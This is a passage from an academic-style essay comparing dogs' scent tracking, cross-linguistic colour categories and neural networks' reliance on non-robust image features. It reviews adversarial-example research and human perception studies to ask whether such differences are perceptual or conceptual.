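The previous section left open whether a dog treats a smell as evidence of something further or just sorts things by smell. *Ball or Stuffed Toy* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes an experiment in which Bräuer and Belger tested this. They had 48 dogs follow scent trails, each laid with one of two toys that the dog liked to fetch. At the end, the dog found either the toy that had made the trail or the other one. In the first round, quite a few dogs that found the wrong toy noticed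 it but kept sniffing around, probably for the toy they had been tracking. This hesitation disappeared in later rounds, perhaps because the dogs got to play no matter which toy they fetched, or because the room still smelled of earlier trials.

Bräuer and Blasi (2021), in *Dogs display owner-specific expectations based on olfaction*, called that evidence inconclusive and repeated the test with people as the targets. Each of 54 dogs followed the trail of one familiar person, usually an owner, on two visits at least a week apart. On one of the visits, the dog found a different familiar person at the end. Bräuer and Blasi combined sniffing, jumping, leaving the room and similar behaviour into an index of excitement, which was 0.79 points higher after a swap (p = 0.015). Individual dogs varied by more than that, with a standard deviation of 1.05. The owners also knew whether they had been swapped,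 so they might have influenced the dogs.

The results suggest that a dog following a trail expects a particular person or toy, but it may expect only a matching smell and react when the smell at the end is different. A stronger test would be to rub the scent of a favourite toy onto an identical new one and see whether the dog accepts it. Even if a dog clearly expected one individual, that wouldn't show which things it groups together. Dogs also don't always use odour so precisely. *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions* reports that dogs often followed a single person's trail over long distances but chose the right trail among several only as often as chance would predict.

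### Same eyes, different colours

Russian uses *goluboy* for light blue and *siniy* for dark blue, and has no single basic word for both. An English speaker can see that the sky is lighter than a navy uniform but still calls both blue. Other languages have one word for both blue and green. Their speakers may be able to see the difference between the two and still treat them as interchangeable, according to *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests*.

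Such a speaker and a colour-blind person might each use one word for both cyan and the colour of grass. If we gave them a meter that measured the colours, the colour-blind person would have a reason to change the word they use, but the other speaker would not, because they could already see the difference.

A comparison of Korean and English speakers comes closest to holding the senses fixed. *Language and Color Perception* describes experiments on Korean colour terms that have no English equivalent. The two groups had the same discrimination thresholds, meaning they needed equally large physical differences to tell colours apart. Only the Korean speakers responded differently to colours on either side of the boundary between the Korean terms.

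However, these differences between languages are limited. In *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) describe colour categories as remarkably consistent across languages and attribute this partly to the way all people perceive colour. The senses therefore help shape which categories people form, but don't fully determine them.

### Can learning a category change what people perceive?

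Categories may in turn influence the senses. After people learn to sort things into two groups, members of different groups can start to look less alike and members of the same group more alike, an effect psychologists call categorical perception. If this is a real change in perception, two people who learn different categories will have slightly different evidence, so the two kinds of difference are not independent.

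Psychologists first found the effect in speech, where listeners hear a gradual change from *b* through *d* to *g* as three distinct sounds. *Categorical perception and language evolution* reports that infants can distinguish the sounds of all languages but increasingly group together sounds that their own language doesn't contrast. Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues (2019), in *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates*, trained adults to sort visual textures into two categories by trial and error. About half succeeded, and those who did then rated textures from different categories as less alike than before. Jacoby and Kellman (2026), in *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, found that learning to classify skin lesions also changed how similar the lesions seemed.

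People who have just learned two categories may base their similarity ratings on them, even if the textures look the same as before. *Haptic Categorical Perception of Shape* partly avoids this problem by measuring discrimination. Blindfolded people handled 3D-printed objects whose shapes varied in small steps. After learning two categories, they were better at telling apart objects on either side of the boundary, as measured by d′. The paper notes that learning to label things doesn't always have this effect.

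The evidence from colour is harder to interpret. Winawer and colleagues (2007) asked Russian speakers to tell shades of blue apart quickly. The speakers did better when one shade was *goluboy* and the other *siniy*, but this advantage disappeared when they did a verbal task at the same time. A spatial task did not remove it. If years of using the two words had permanently sharpened their vision, the verbal task should not have removed the advantage either. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language and thought* explains the alternative, that the words influenced the comparison as people made it.

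Memory could also explain some results. In one common task, people see a colour briefly, then pick it out from a pair. English speakers do better when the pair straddles the English boundary between green and blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better across the boundaries of their own colour terms, but not across the English ones. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* argues that people who remember a shade imperfectly may use its category to fill in what they have forgotten. Their categories would then distort their memory of the colour rather than their perception of it.

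*Language writ large* says that learned categorical perception exists but is weak and subtle. It describes the idea that colour names change how the main colours look as mostly false. The dispute has continued into 2026, according to *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*.

Even if the effect is real, it mostly concerns small differences near a boundary. Learning the word "red" doesn't give a protanope the missing cones, and English speakers can easily see the difference between pale and dark blue without having two basic words for them. So giving two judges the same strong evidence can still distinguish a difference in perception from a difference in categories, provided that the examples are well above both judges' detection thresholds. Near a boundary, it may be impossible to tell the two apart.

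## Do models use real signals that people cannot see?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that tiny perturbations fool image classifiers because the classifiers rely on real signals that people can't see. On their account, ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and networks learn to use them because nothing in training favours a cat's ears over any other equally predictive clue. An attacker can then fool a network by reversing the faint patterns without changing the ears.

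### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as how furry the picture looks. They rescale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Take a classifier that only separates trucks from frogs, and let the label y be +1 for a truck and −1 for a frog. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, which means that for some positive ρ

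$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\;\ge\;\rho$$

where E is the average over all pictures and their labels. It is robustly useful if it still tends to match the label after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for every picture, so that for some positive γ

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but the attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong class.

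Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what this means for a simple feature that multiplies the pixel values by weights a and adds them up. Against perturbations of size ε, its usefulness is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\;-\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The fraction compares how strongly the feature reacts to a deliberate change with how much it varies naturally from picture to picture. If the feature's ordinary usefulness is 0.3 and the fraction is 2, a perturbation of size 0.1 lowers the usefulness to 0.1, and one of size 0.25 lowers it to −0.2.

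None of these definitions refers to people. A feature is non-robust because a small change can reverse it, and the only link to human sight is that people usually find such changes hard to see. People can also miss a robust feature if nobody has thought to look for it.

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. Several questioned the paper's definitions. Goh split CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs into patterns ranging from coarse to fine, and found that the fine ones were both less useful and less robust. No single pattern was clearly useful and non-robust, but Goh could construct a feature that was both in two ways. One was to add up many fragile patterns that were each almost useless. The other was to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture fits the definition, even though the part that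 predicts the label isn't the part an attacker can reverse. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all real data.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conceded that the definition allows Goh's mixtures, but replied that their experiments would have failed if networks relied on those mixtures. They also welcomed a comment by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, who had shown that networks can learn to classify pictures from high-frequency information alone, the fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next and looks meaningless to people. So the case for hidden signals depends more on the experiments than on the definitions.

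### Removing the fragile signals

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a training set without non-robust features. They started with an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features. Just before its last step, the network represents each picture as a list of numbers. For each training picture, say of a frog, they picked another picture at random and adjusted its pixels until its list nearly matched the frog's. They labelled the result "frog". Because they had picked the starting picture at random, whatever else remained of it did not help predict the label.

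They then trained a new network on these rebuilt pictures, without any attacks, and tested it on the original test pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. They measured a perturbation by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about 2.3 of the 255 steps.

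| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The training method was the same in three of the four rows, so the difference in resistance between those rows must come from the pictures. This counts against explanations based only on the training method or the network's design.

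The effect looked smaller in later tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and measured a robust accuracy of about 12% after ordinary training on rebuilt pictures. At the usual limit of 8/255, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. It also found that the original procedure for rebuilding the pictures had removed only some of their non-robust features.

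### Learning from labels that look wrong

The better-known experiment did the reverse and made non-robust features the only useful guide to the correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture until an ordinary network assigned it to the next class on the list. They then stored the picture with its new label, so cats were labelled "deer" and deer were labelled "dog". To a person, the pictures look almost unaltered and every label looks wrong.

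Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with correct labels. It got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. A person who had learned from the same collection would call every real deer a dog and score close to zero. On a nine-class selection from ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the network scored 64.4%. In another version, they chose each new label at random, and the scores rose to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on the ImageNet selection.

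The new network had never seen a real deer with the label "deer". If it recognises real deer, the perturbations must have contained something that pictures of deer also contain. Engstrom and colleagues contrasted this with the case where adversarial examples are only glitches. If the original network had relied heavily on some meaningless quantity, an attacker could fool it by changing that quantity. A second network could learn to use the same quantity, but it would then do badly on real photographs.

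This may also explain why perturbations made for one network often fool others, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. If several networks learn the same faint patterns from the data, reversing those patterns will mislead them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

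### Could the signals be faint versions of visible ones?

Perhaps the perturbations contained weak versions of cues that people use. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack meant to make a network call a dog an airplane. Airplanes usually appear against blue sky, so the attack may make the picture slightly bluer. If the labels are chosen at random, the dog's shape doesn't predict them, and a network could learn something from even a slight tint. Goh raised this possibility in another Distill comment, calling it robust feature leakage.

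Ilyas and colleagues' own results show that leakage occurs. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, a new network trained on the perturbed images with random labels scored 25.2% on real photographs. A network trained with labels shifted by one class scored 5.8%, which is worse than guessing, and 65.5% of its answers were shifted in the same way as its training labels. The visible content of each training picture strongly indicated the wrong class, and a faint visible cue couldn't outweigh it. So leakage may explain part of the 63.3% score with random labels, but it doesn't explain the 43.7% score with shifted labels well.

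Even a leaked signal would be a perceptual difference if the tint was too faint for people to see. But the difference would be more like having sharper eyesight than like having a sense that people lack.

Eric Wallace offered a different explanation based on distillation, the training of one network to copy another's behaviour. Engstrom and colleagues describe his experiments as showing that a network can learn something useful from pictures that another network has simply mislabelled. A moderately good network might label a horse as a frog because the background is green. A new network that learns from this label will associate green with frogs, and will do better than chance on real frogs. Wallace also taught a network to recognise handwritten digits using wrongly labelled pictures of clothing.

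Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restated their own claim. The second network can't be copying the first one's parameters, because the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs. It must be learning features, and these must be useful on real photographs or it would fail on them. This is a good answer to the charge that the result is meaningless. But Wallace's experiments also show that labels can look absurd to people even when the signal behind them is visible, such as a green background. The evidence that people can't see the signals in Ilyas and colleagues' pictures is that the perturbations are small, and separate experiments are needed to test how people respond to such perturbations.

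### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no signal that a new network can learn. An ordinary attack moves a picture towards whatever the attacked network f treats as evidence for the new class. Nakkiran's attack also used ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, and searched for a perturbed picture x′ that minimised

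$$L(f, x', y_{\text{new}})\;+\;\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x', y)\big]$$

The left part is small when the attacked network gives the new label. The right part is small when the other networks still give the original one. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, using perturbations of up to 8/255:

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
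| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the perturbed pictures: correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the perturbed pictures: shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's perturbed pictures learned to call deer dogs, as a person would. These perturbations exploited errors peculiar to one network.

Nakkiran also built a task in which no hidden signal could cause adversarial examples. The pictures were all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule based on brightness still classifies the pictures correctly when every pixel changes by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changing the pixels by 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. The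 network had been robust after one pass through the training data, and became vulnerable by fitting the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that errors can produce adversarial examples, and said they had only meant to show that fixing the errors would not make adversarial examples disappear. They added that their network had learned more from the hidden signals than from the visible content, since 43.7% of its answers were correct and 16.2% matched the shifted labels. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with the ordinary attack, the network learned more from the visible content, with 23.7% of its answers correct and 40.4% matching the shifted labels. How much a network relies on the hidden signals therefore depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

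Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each type is. For each attacked network, they trained four others of the same design from different random starting points. They then measured how much a perturbation changed the four networks' average output, as a fraction of the usual difference in output between real pictures of the two classes. A value near 0 suggests an error peculiar to one network, while a value near 1 suggests a change in features that all of them use. Weak attacks often produced errors peculiar to one network, but stronger ones mostly changed shared features. The two types also responded differently to slight cropping, rotation or recolouring. Examples from an ordinary attack kept their false label 95.1% of the time, whereas 85.7% of those made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct one.

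Adversarial examples therefore have more than one cause. But the measure assumes that whatever fools several similar networks is a real feature of the data, and research on the internal workings of networks gives a reason to doubt that.

### Do other ways of training use the same signals?

These networks all learned from labels, so Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks trained without them. They tried three training methods: contrastive learning, where a network learns to recognise two altered versions of a picture as the same picture; masked image modelling, where it learns to fill in missing patches; and diffusion, where it learns to remove added noise. They trained each network on pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal summary of each picture. They scored each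 result as a fraction of what the same method achieved with natural pictures.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 when the network learned from labels but only 0.141 when it learned by diffusion. Robust features scored at least 0.86 with both methods. Perturbations also transferred well between networks of different designs that learned from labels, but poorly between networks of the same design that learned by different methods.

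Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that help under only one kind of training. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to the training pictures of one class so that a network will associate the mark with that class. In their view, a truly useful feature should help under many kinds of training, as the features people use do.

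That is a demanding standard for calling a signal real. A backdoor mark really is in the picture, even though it has nothing to do with the object. Training without labels also does little to preserve a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. The woman's scent likewise shows whose gloves they are, even though it wouldn't help someone knit a copy.

The comparison with a backdoor raises a more serious worry, that the signals may be accidents of how people assembled the data, like the difference in urine preparation that the cancer-detection dogs had learned. As a limited check, Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs collected by other researchers. The network trained with shifted labels scored 44%, about the same as before, and the one trained with random labels scored 55%. So the signals are at least not confined to the original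 test pictures.

### Interference between stored features

More recent work suggests that networks may fail because of how they store features. A layer of a network represents a picture as a list of numbers, and researchers often think of each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, some of their directions can't be at right angles, so activating one feature will slightly activate others. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap usually does little harm, because only a few features are present in any one picture.

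An attacker can make many small overlaps add up. If the direction for "ship" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features, raising each feature by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "ship", even though nothing in the picture looks more like a ship.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on an artificial task. Each input was a list of numbers giving the evidence for several classes, and the right answer was the class with the largest total, so they could recompute the right answer after every perturbation. The attacks closely matched the direction that the overlaps predicted, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. When the network had enough room to store every class separately, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

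The failures in this task are plainly errors, because the network receives all the evidence and a formula determines the correct answer. Attacks on one network still often worked on others. When the input data had a strong structure, separately trained networks arranged their features in the same way and 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with only 5% when the inputs were independent of one another. Many networks can therefore share an error that carries no signal about the right answer. This weakens the link that Crawford and colleagues, and Engstrom and colleagues, draw between transfer and real features.

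It is less clear how much interference matters in real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a narrow layer before the final step. When this layer held only two numbers for the ten classes, overlaps between the classes predicted the pattern of attacks with a correlation of 0.89, but accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 58.7%. With ten numbers, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They concluded that interference is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary.

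Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they found that increasing superposition made the networks easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In an ordinary image classifier, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as unaltered pictures did. They suggest that superposition could also explain why networks learn from pictures with wrong labels, because the perturbations would activate traces of many useful features at once. If so, the new network could learn to recognise real deer even if the original photographs of deer contained no special faint signal. But Gorton and Lewis did not test this explanation, and they could not directly change the amount of superposition in a real classifier.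 Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that researchers still don't know how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks, or whether it is necessary.

### Hidden signals in medical images

Medical images offer a clearer test, because the right answer often depends on a fact about the patient, not on how people would describe the picture. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five kinds of medical image. Networks that learned only from the perturbations scored 81.6% at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays (guessing gives 50%) and 59.2% at classifying tissue on microscope slides (guessing gives 11%).

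These signals were useful but easily disrupted. On the unaltered slides, an ordinary network scored 88.6% and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. After changes such as blurring, added noise and compression, the ordinary network fell to 24.9% and the adversarially trained one to 45.8%. The better choice for a hospital might therefore depend on how consistent its images are.

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known how to do. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. The researchers took the correct answers from medical records, so a different concept of "male" can't explain the network's success.

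In a study published in 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues then tried to find out what such a network was using. They examined which parts of the photographs affected a network's answers and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Two further sets of photographs confirmed five of them. Men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches, for example, and a darker area around the optic nerve. The researchers taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors were no better than chance at telling men's eyes from women's, and afterwards they did much better.

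Once the doctors had the network's evidence in a form they could use, their answers moved towards the network's, as we would expect if the difference was one of perception. But the signs had always been visible, and people had failed to notice them. The signs also aren't known to be non-robust. The study therefore shows that networks can find real evidence that experts miss, but not that adversarial examples exploit such evidence.

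The signal in X-rays is still unknown. Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, ranking pairs of patients correctly 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the data. Radiologists can't do this, and the networks still did well after the researchers had removed much of the coarse or fine detail. Body mass index and patterns of disease did not explain the result. The correct answer was whatever race the patients had reported, so anything the networks detected in the X-rays could only be evidence of that answer.

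### Does unfamiliar evidence mean a different concept?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks the work of Ilyas and colleagues shows that models use features that people don't use. The dog does too when it uses the woman's scent, but this alone doesn't show whether the dog and the neighbour are looking for different gloves. Shah's reading is therefore compatible with a purely perceptual difference. The evidence supports his reading for at least some adversarial examples, though interference inside networks may account for part of what looked like hidden signals.

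The philosopher Timo Freiesleben goes further and infers that networks have different concepts. If using unfamiliar evidence were enough to establish this, the dog would have a different concept of the woman's gloves just because it has a better sense of smell, and the ophthalmologists would have acquired a new concept of a male patient when they learned to look at blood vessels. Both conclusions are implausible unless each way of recognising something involves its own concept.

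A weaker, more reasonable inference is that a network that responds to a faint pattern may have a concept of that pattern which people lack, just as a dog may have a concept of a scent for which people have no word. But having this extra concept doesn't mean that the network's concept of a cat is different from people's. For that, the pattern would have to determine what the network counts as a cat, as well as help it recognise cats.

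The experiment with wrong labels can't show whether a network treats the pattern as a sign of deer or as what makes something a deer. In either case, the network would recognise many real deer after training on the relabelled pictures, and an attacker could fool it by adding the pattern to a cat. Ordinary photographs in which the pattern is misleading can't settle the question either. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports a set of unaltered test pictures on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features. A network that treats these features as signs of a class would give the same answers on those pictures as one that treats them as what defines the class.

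Cameron Buckner, another philosopher, suggested in 2020 that the features may be artefacts, which are by-products of how networks process pictures but can still be predictive. Similarly, the pitch of a siren drops as an ambulance passes, and although the siren itself hasn't changed, the drop reliably shows that the ambulance is now moving away. If a network relies on effects like this, its evidence depends partly on how it processes pictures.

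This suggestion would apply to the dog only if the scent came from something in the dog's nose and not from the gloves. We could check by testing the gloves with a chemical detector. Delavari and colleagues did the equivalent for the retina with the length of blood vessels, which anyone can measure without a neural network. For ordinary photographs, the closest equivalent is Goh's sum of fragile patterns, a fixed formula that anyone can apply to pictures of trucks and frogs. That signal, at least, is in the pictures, but Goh did not show that trained networks rely on it. Li and colleagues' results fit Buckner's suggestion better because they tie the usefulness of non-robust features to one way of training.

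## Are adversarial perturbations really invisible to people?

The experiments with wrongly labelled pictures suggest that small perturbations can carry real information about a class. This points to a difference in perception only if people can't pick up the same information. Tests on people, and later on monkeys, show that whether a perturbation is invisible depends on what "invisible" means and on which network produced the perturbation. Researchers have often assumed that people can't pick up the information because the perturbations are so small.

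In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) defined adversarial examples as inputs that someone designed to cause a mistake. They warned that such examples don't have to be invisible or make a model disagree with people. If either were required, nobody could make an adversarial example for a human being, since a picture that changes what a person sees is not invisible to that person.

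Some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, have a right answer whatever people think, and people in a hurry often get it wrong. The right label for a perturbed photograph is harder to define, because the image no longer records a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues treated the original picture's label as correct, assuming that their perturbations were too small to change it.

### Four meanings of "imperceptible"

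The word "imperceptible" can describe at least four different findings:

| Finding | What happens in a test |
|---|---|
| People can't detect the change at all | Even with the original beside it, they pick out the altered picture no better than chance |
| People detect it only by comparison | They can pick the altered picture from a pair, but can't say whether a single picture is altered |
| People see it but keep the same label | They notice some noise and still call the animal a panda |
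| People don't notice it, but it sways them | Their choices shift towards the attacker's class |

A change that people can't detect at all best supports the idea that networks have a sense people lack. If people see the pattern but ignore it, they have the evidence but may not know what it indicates, like the ophthalmologists before their training. If the pattern influences their judgments, they are sensitive to some of the same evidence as the network, though perhaps much less so.

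The famous panda is an extreme case. Elsayed and colleagues noted that its perturbation was smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so such a file can't store it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, added that perturbations like this are often too small for a monitor to display, in which case the signal never reaches people's eyes.

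Most perturbations are larger, and how visible they are depends on more than their size. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which people looked for signs of tampering in 50 pictures, half of them perturbed. They flagged 42% of the perturbed pictures when each colour value could change by up to 16 steps, and 27.4% when the limit was 8. Without the rates at which they flagged unperturbed pictures, we can't tell how much they could see. In a second test, ten people looked at pictures altered by four methods, all with the 16-step limit, and picked the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures altered by one method and about 30% of those altered by another.

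Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the weakest perturbations but fairly often noticed stronger ones, including some at the usual limit of 8/255. So people can sometimes see a perturbation that stays within that limit.

How often people detect a perturbation also depends on how the question is asked. *IAP* (2025) describes a study in which 28 people with a background in machine learning compared original pictures with copies that had a small altered patch. They correctly identified the altered copy 94.5% of the time for one kind of patch and 4.2% for another. Guessing between the two pictures would have given 50%, but participants could also answer that both looked clean. The 4.2% may therefore partly reflect a reluctance to report a change without being fairly sure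 of it. Participants might have done better than chance if they had been required to choose one of the two pictures.

### Chains of pictures that look the same

In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov (2025) calls two different inputs Doppelgängers if a person, at a given time and in a given context, can't tell that they differ. If a classifier gives them different labels, they are adversarial Doppelgängers. Kamberov thinks these are quite unlike most known adversarial examples, which people can readily tell from the originals.

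Being indistinguishable doesn't carry over along a chain. Kamberov's example uses Weber's law, which holds that people notice a difference in, say, brightness only when it exceeds a fixed fraction k. A light of brightness x then looks the same as any light of brightness y for which

$$\frac{x}{1+k} \;<\; y \;<\; (1+k)\,x$$

Suppose k is 10%, and take three lights with brightnesses of 100, 108 and 116. A person can't tell 100 from 108, or 108 from 116, but can tell 100 from 116. They can then infer that the first two lights differ, because only the first looks different from the third. Whether people can tell two things apart may therefore depend on what else they can see.

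With enough steps, a chain like this links the dimmest light to the brightest. If a classifier labels the first "dim" and the last "bright", somewhere along the chain it must give different labels to two neighbouring lights that look the same. Kamberov shows more generally that if such chains link all the inputs, every classifier that uses two or more labels must separate some pair that people can't tell apart, and no training can prevent it. A person who sorted the lights by a fixed rule using a light meter would also separate two that look the same.

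We can turn any digital picture into any other of the same size in at most 255 stages, changing each colour value by no more than one step at a time. If people can't detect a single stage, every picture of a cat is linked to every picture of a dog by a chain in which neighbouring pictures look identical. A network that labels the cat and the dog differently must change its label somewhere along that chain, so giving different labels to two pictures that look identical doesn't necessarily mean that it detects finer differences or uses stranger categories than we do. But the change could come among blurry pictures that are half cat and half dog, so the argument doesn't explain why ordinary networks change their label right next to clear photographs.

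### Do the perturbations push people the same way?

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations that fool networks also mislead people. They added a stage to ten networks to blur pictures roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, then designed each perturbation to fool all ten at once. The perturbations were large enough for people to see, at 32 of the 255 steps of pixel intensity. Each of 38 participants saw a picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

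As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned some perturbations upside down before adding them to the images, which kept the amount of noise the same but almost completely stopped them from fooling networks. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports results from the same design, also with 38 people, and puts the difference in error rates at 4 to 9 percentage points.

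Another condition tested whether the perturbations pushed people towards a particular class. Participants might briefly see an airplane perturbed towards "dog", with only "dog" and "cat" as possible answers. They chose the targeted class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations were visible to them. Given unlimited time, though, people generally recognised the original object.

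Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used perturbations of 2 to 16 steps. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. Both might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers asked which looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. About 390 people took part in each of three main experiments.

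Even at 2 steps, people chose the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time, which is barely above chance but statistically reliable with so many participants (p = 0.002). A neural network not used to make the perturbations agreed with the attack 85.3% of the time. If we treat both as ordinary choices between two options, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.07 for people and 1.5 for the network. Inattention may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

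Veerabadran and colleagues also considered two simpler explanations. A preference for the less distorted picture would not explain the results, because people would then choose the same picture whether they were asked about cats or trucks. People also made few mistakes when naming a single perturbed picture, even at 16 steps, which suggests that the perturbations had not actually turned the pictures into cats. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, showed a 2-step pair to a live audience and estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the picture perturbed towards "cat". The effect was much larger than in the experiment, but people in the audience could see one another's hands, which may have influenced their answers.

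These results weaken the comparison with a dog's nose. If perturbations shift people's judgments in the same direction as networks', people are at least somewhat sensitive to the same evidence. The difference is then one of degree, though still very large, and it would still count as perceptual.

However, people may be responding to only part of each perturbation. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations from many networks for one picture revealed features that people could easily recognise. Elsayed and colleagues had informally noticed that a picture of a cat looked more like a dog the more networks they used to design the perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two types of network and found that participants preferred perturbations from the type that relied more on shape. These perturbations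 also followed the edges of objects more closely. A single network's perturbation may therefore contain a faint signal that people can use, along with much that means nothing to them.

### Can people guess what the network saw?

Zhou and Firestone asked people to predict a network's mistakes. They told participants that a machine had given each picture a name, sometimes a surprising one, and in most of the eight experiments they asked people to guess that name. Some pictures were computer-generated patterns that looked like nothing in particular, and others were altered digits, photographs or three-dimensional objects. In the first experiment, people were shown the network's label and a random one, and chose the network's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines classify such pictures.

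Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that the agreement was weaker than it appeared. For most experiments, Zhou and Firestone had reported how many people beat chance, which can be a high number even if everyone beats it only slightly. In the version with 48 labels, a person who matched the network on 2 of 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it. About 90% of participants passed this test, but none of the 335 agreed with the network on even half the pictures. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead:

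| Pictures | Labels or pictures to choose from | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated patterns | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Generated patterns | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

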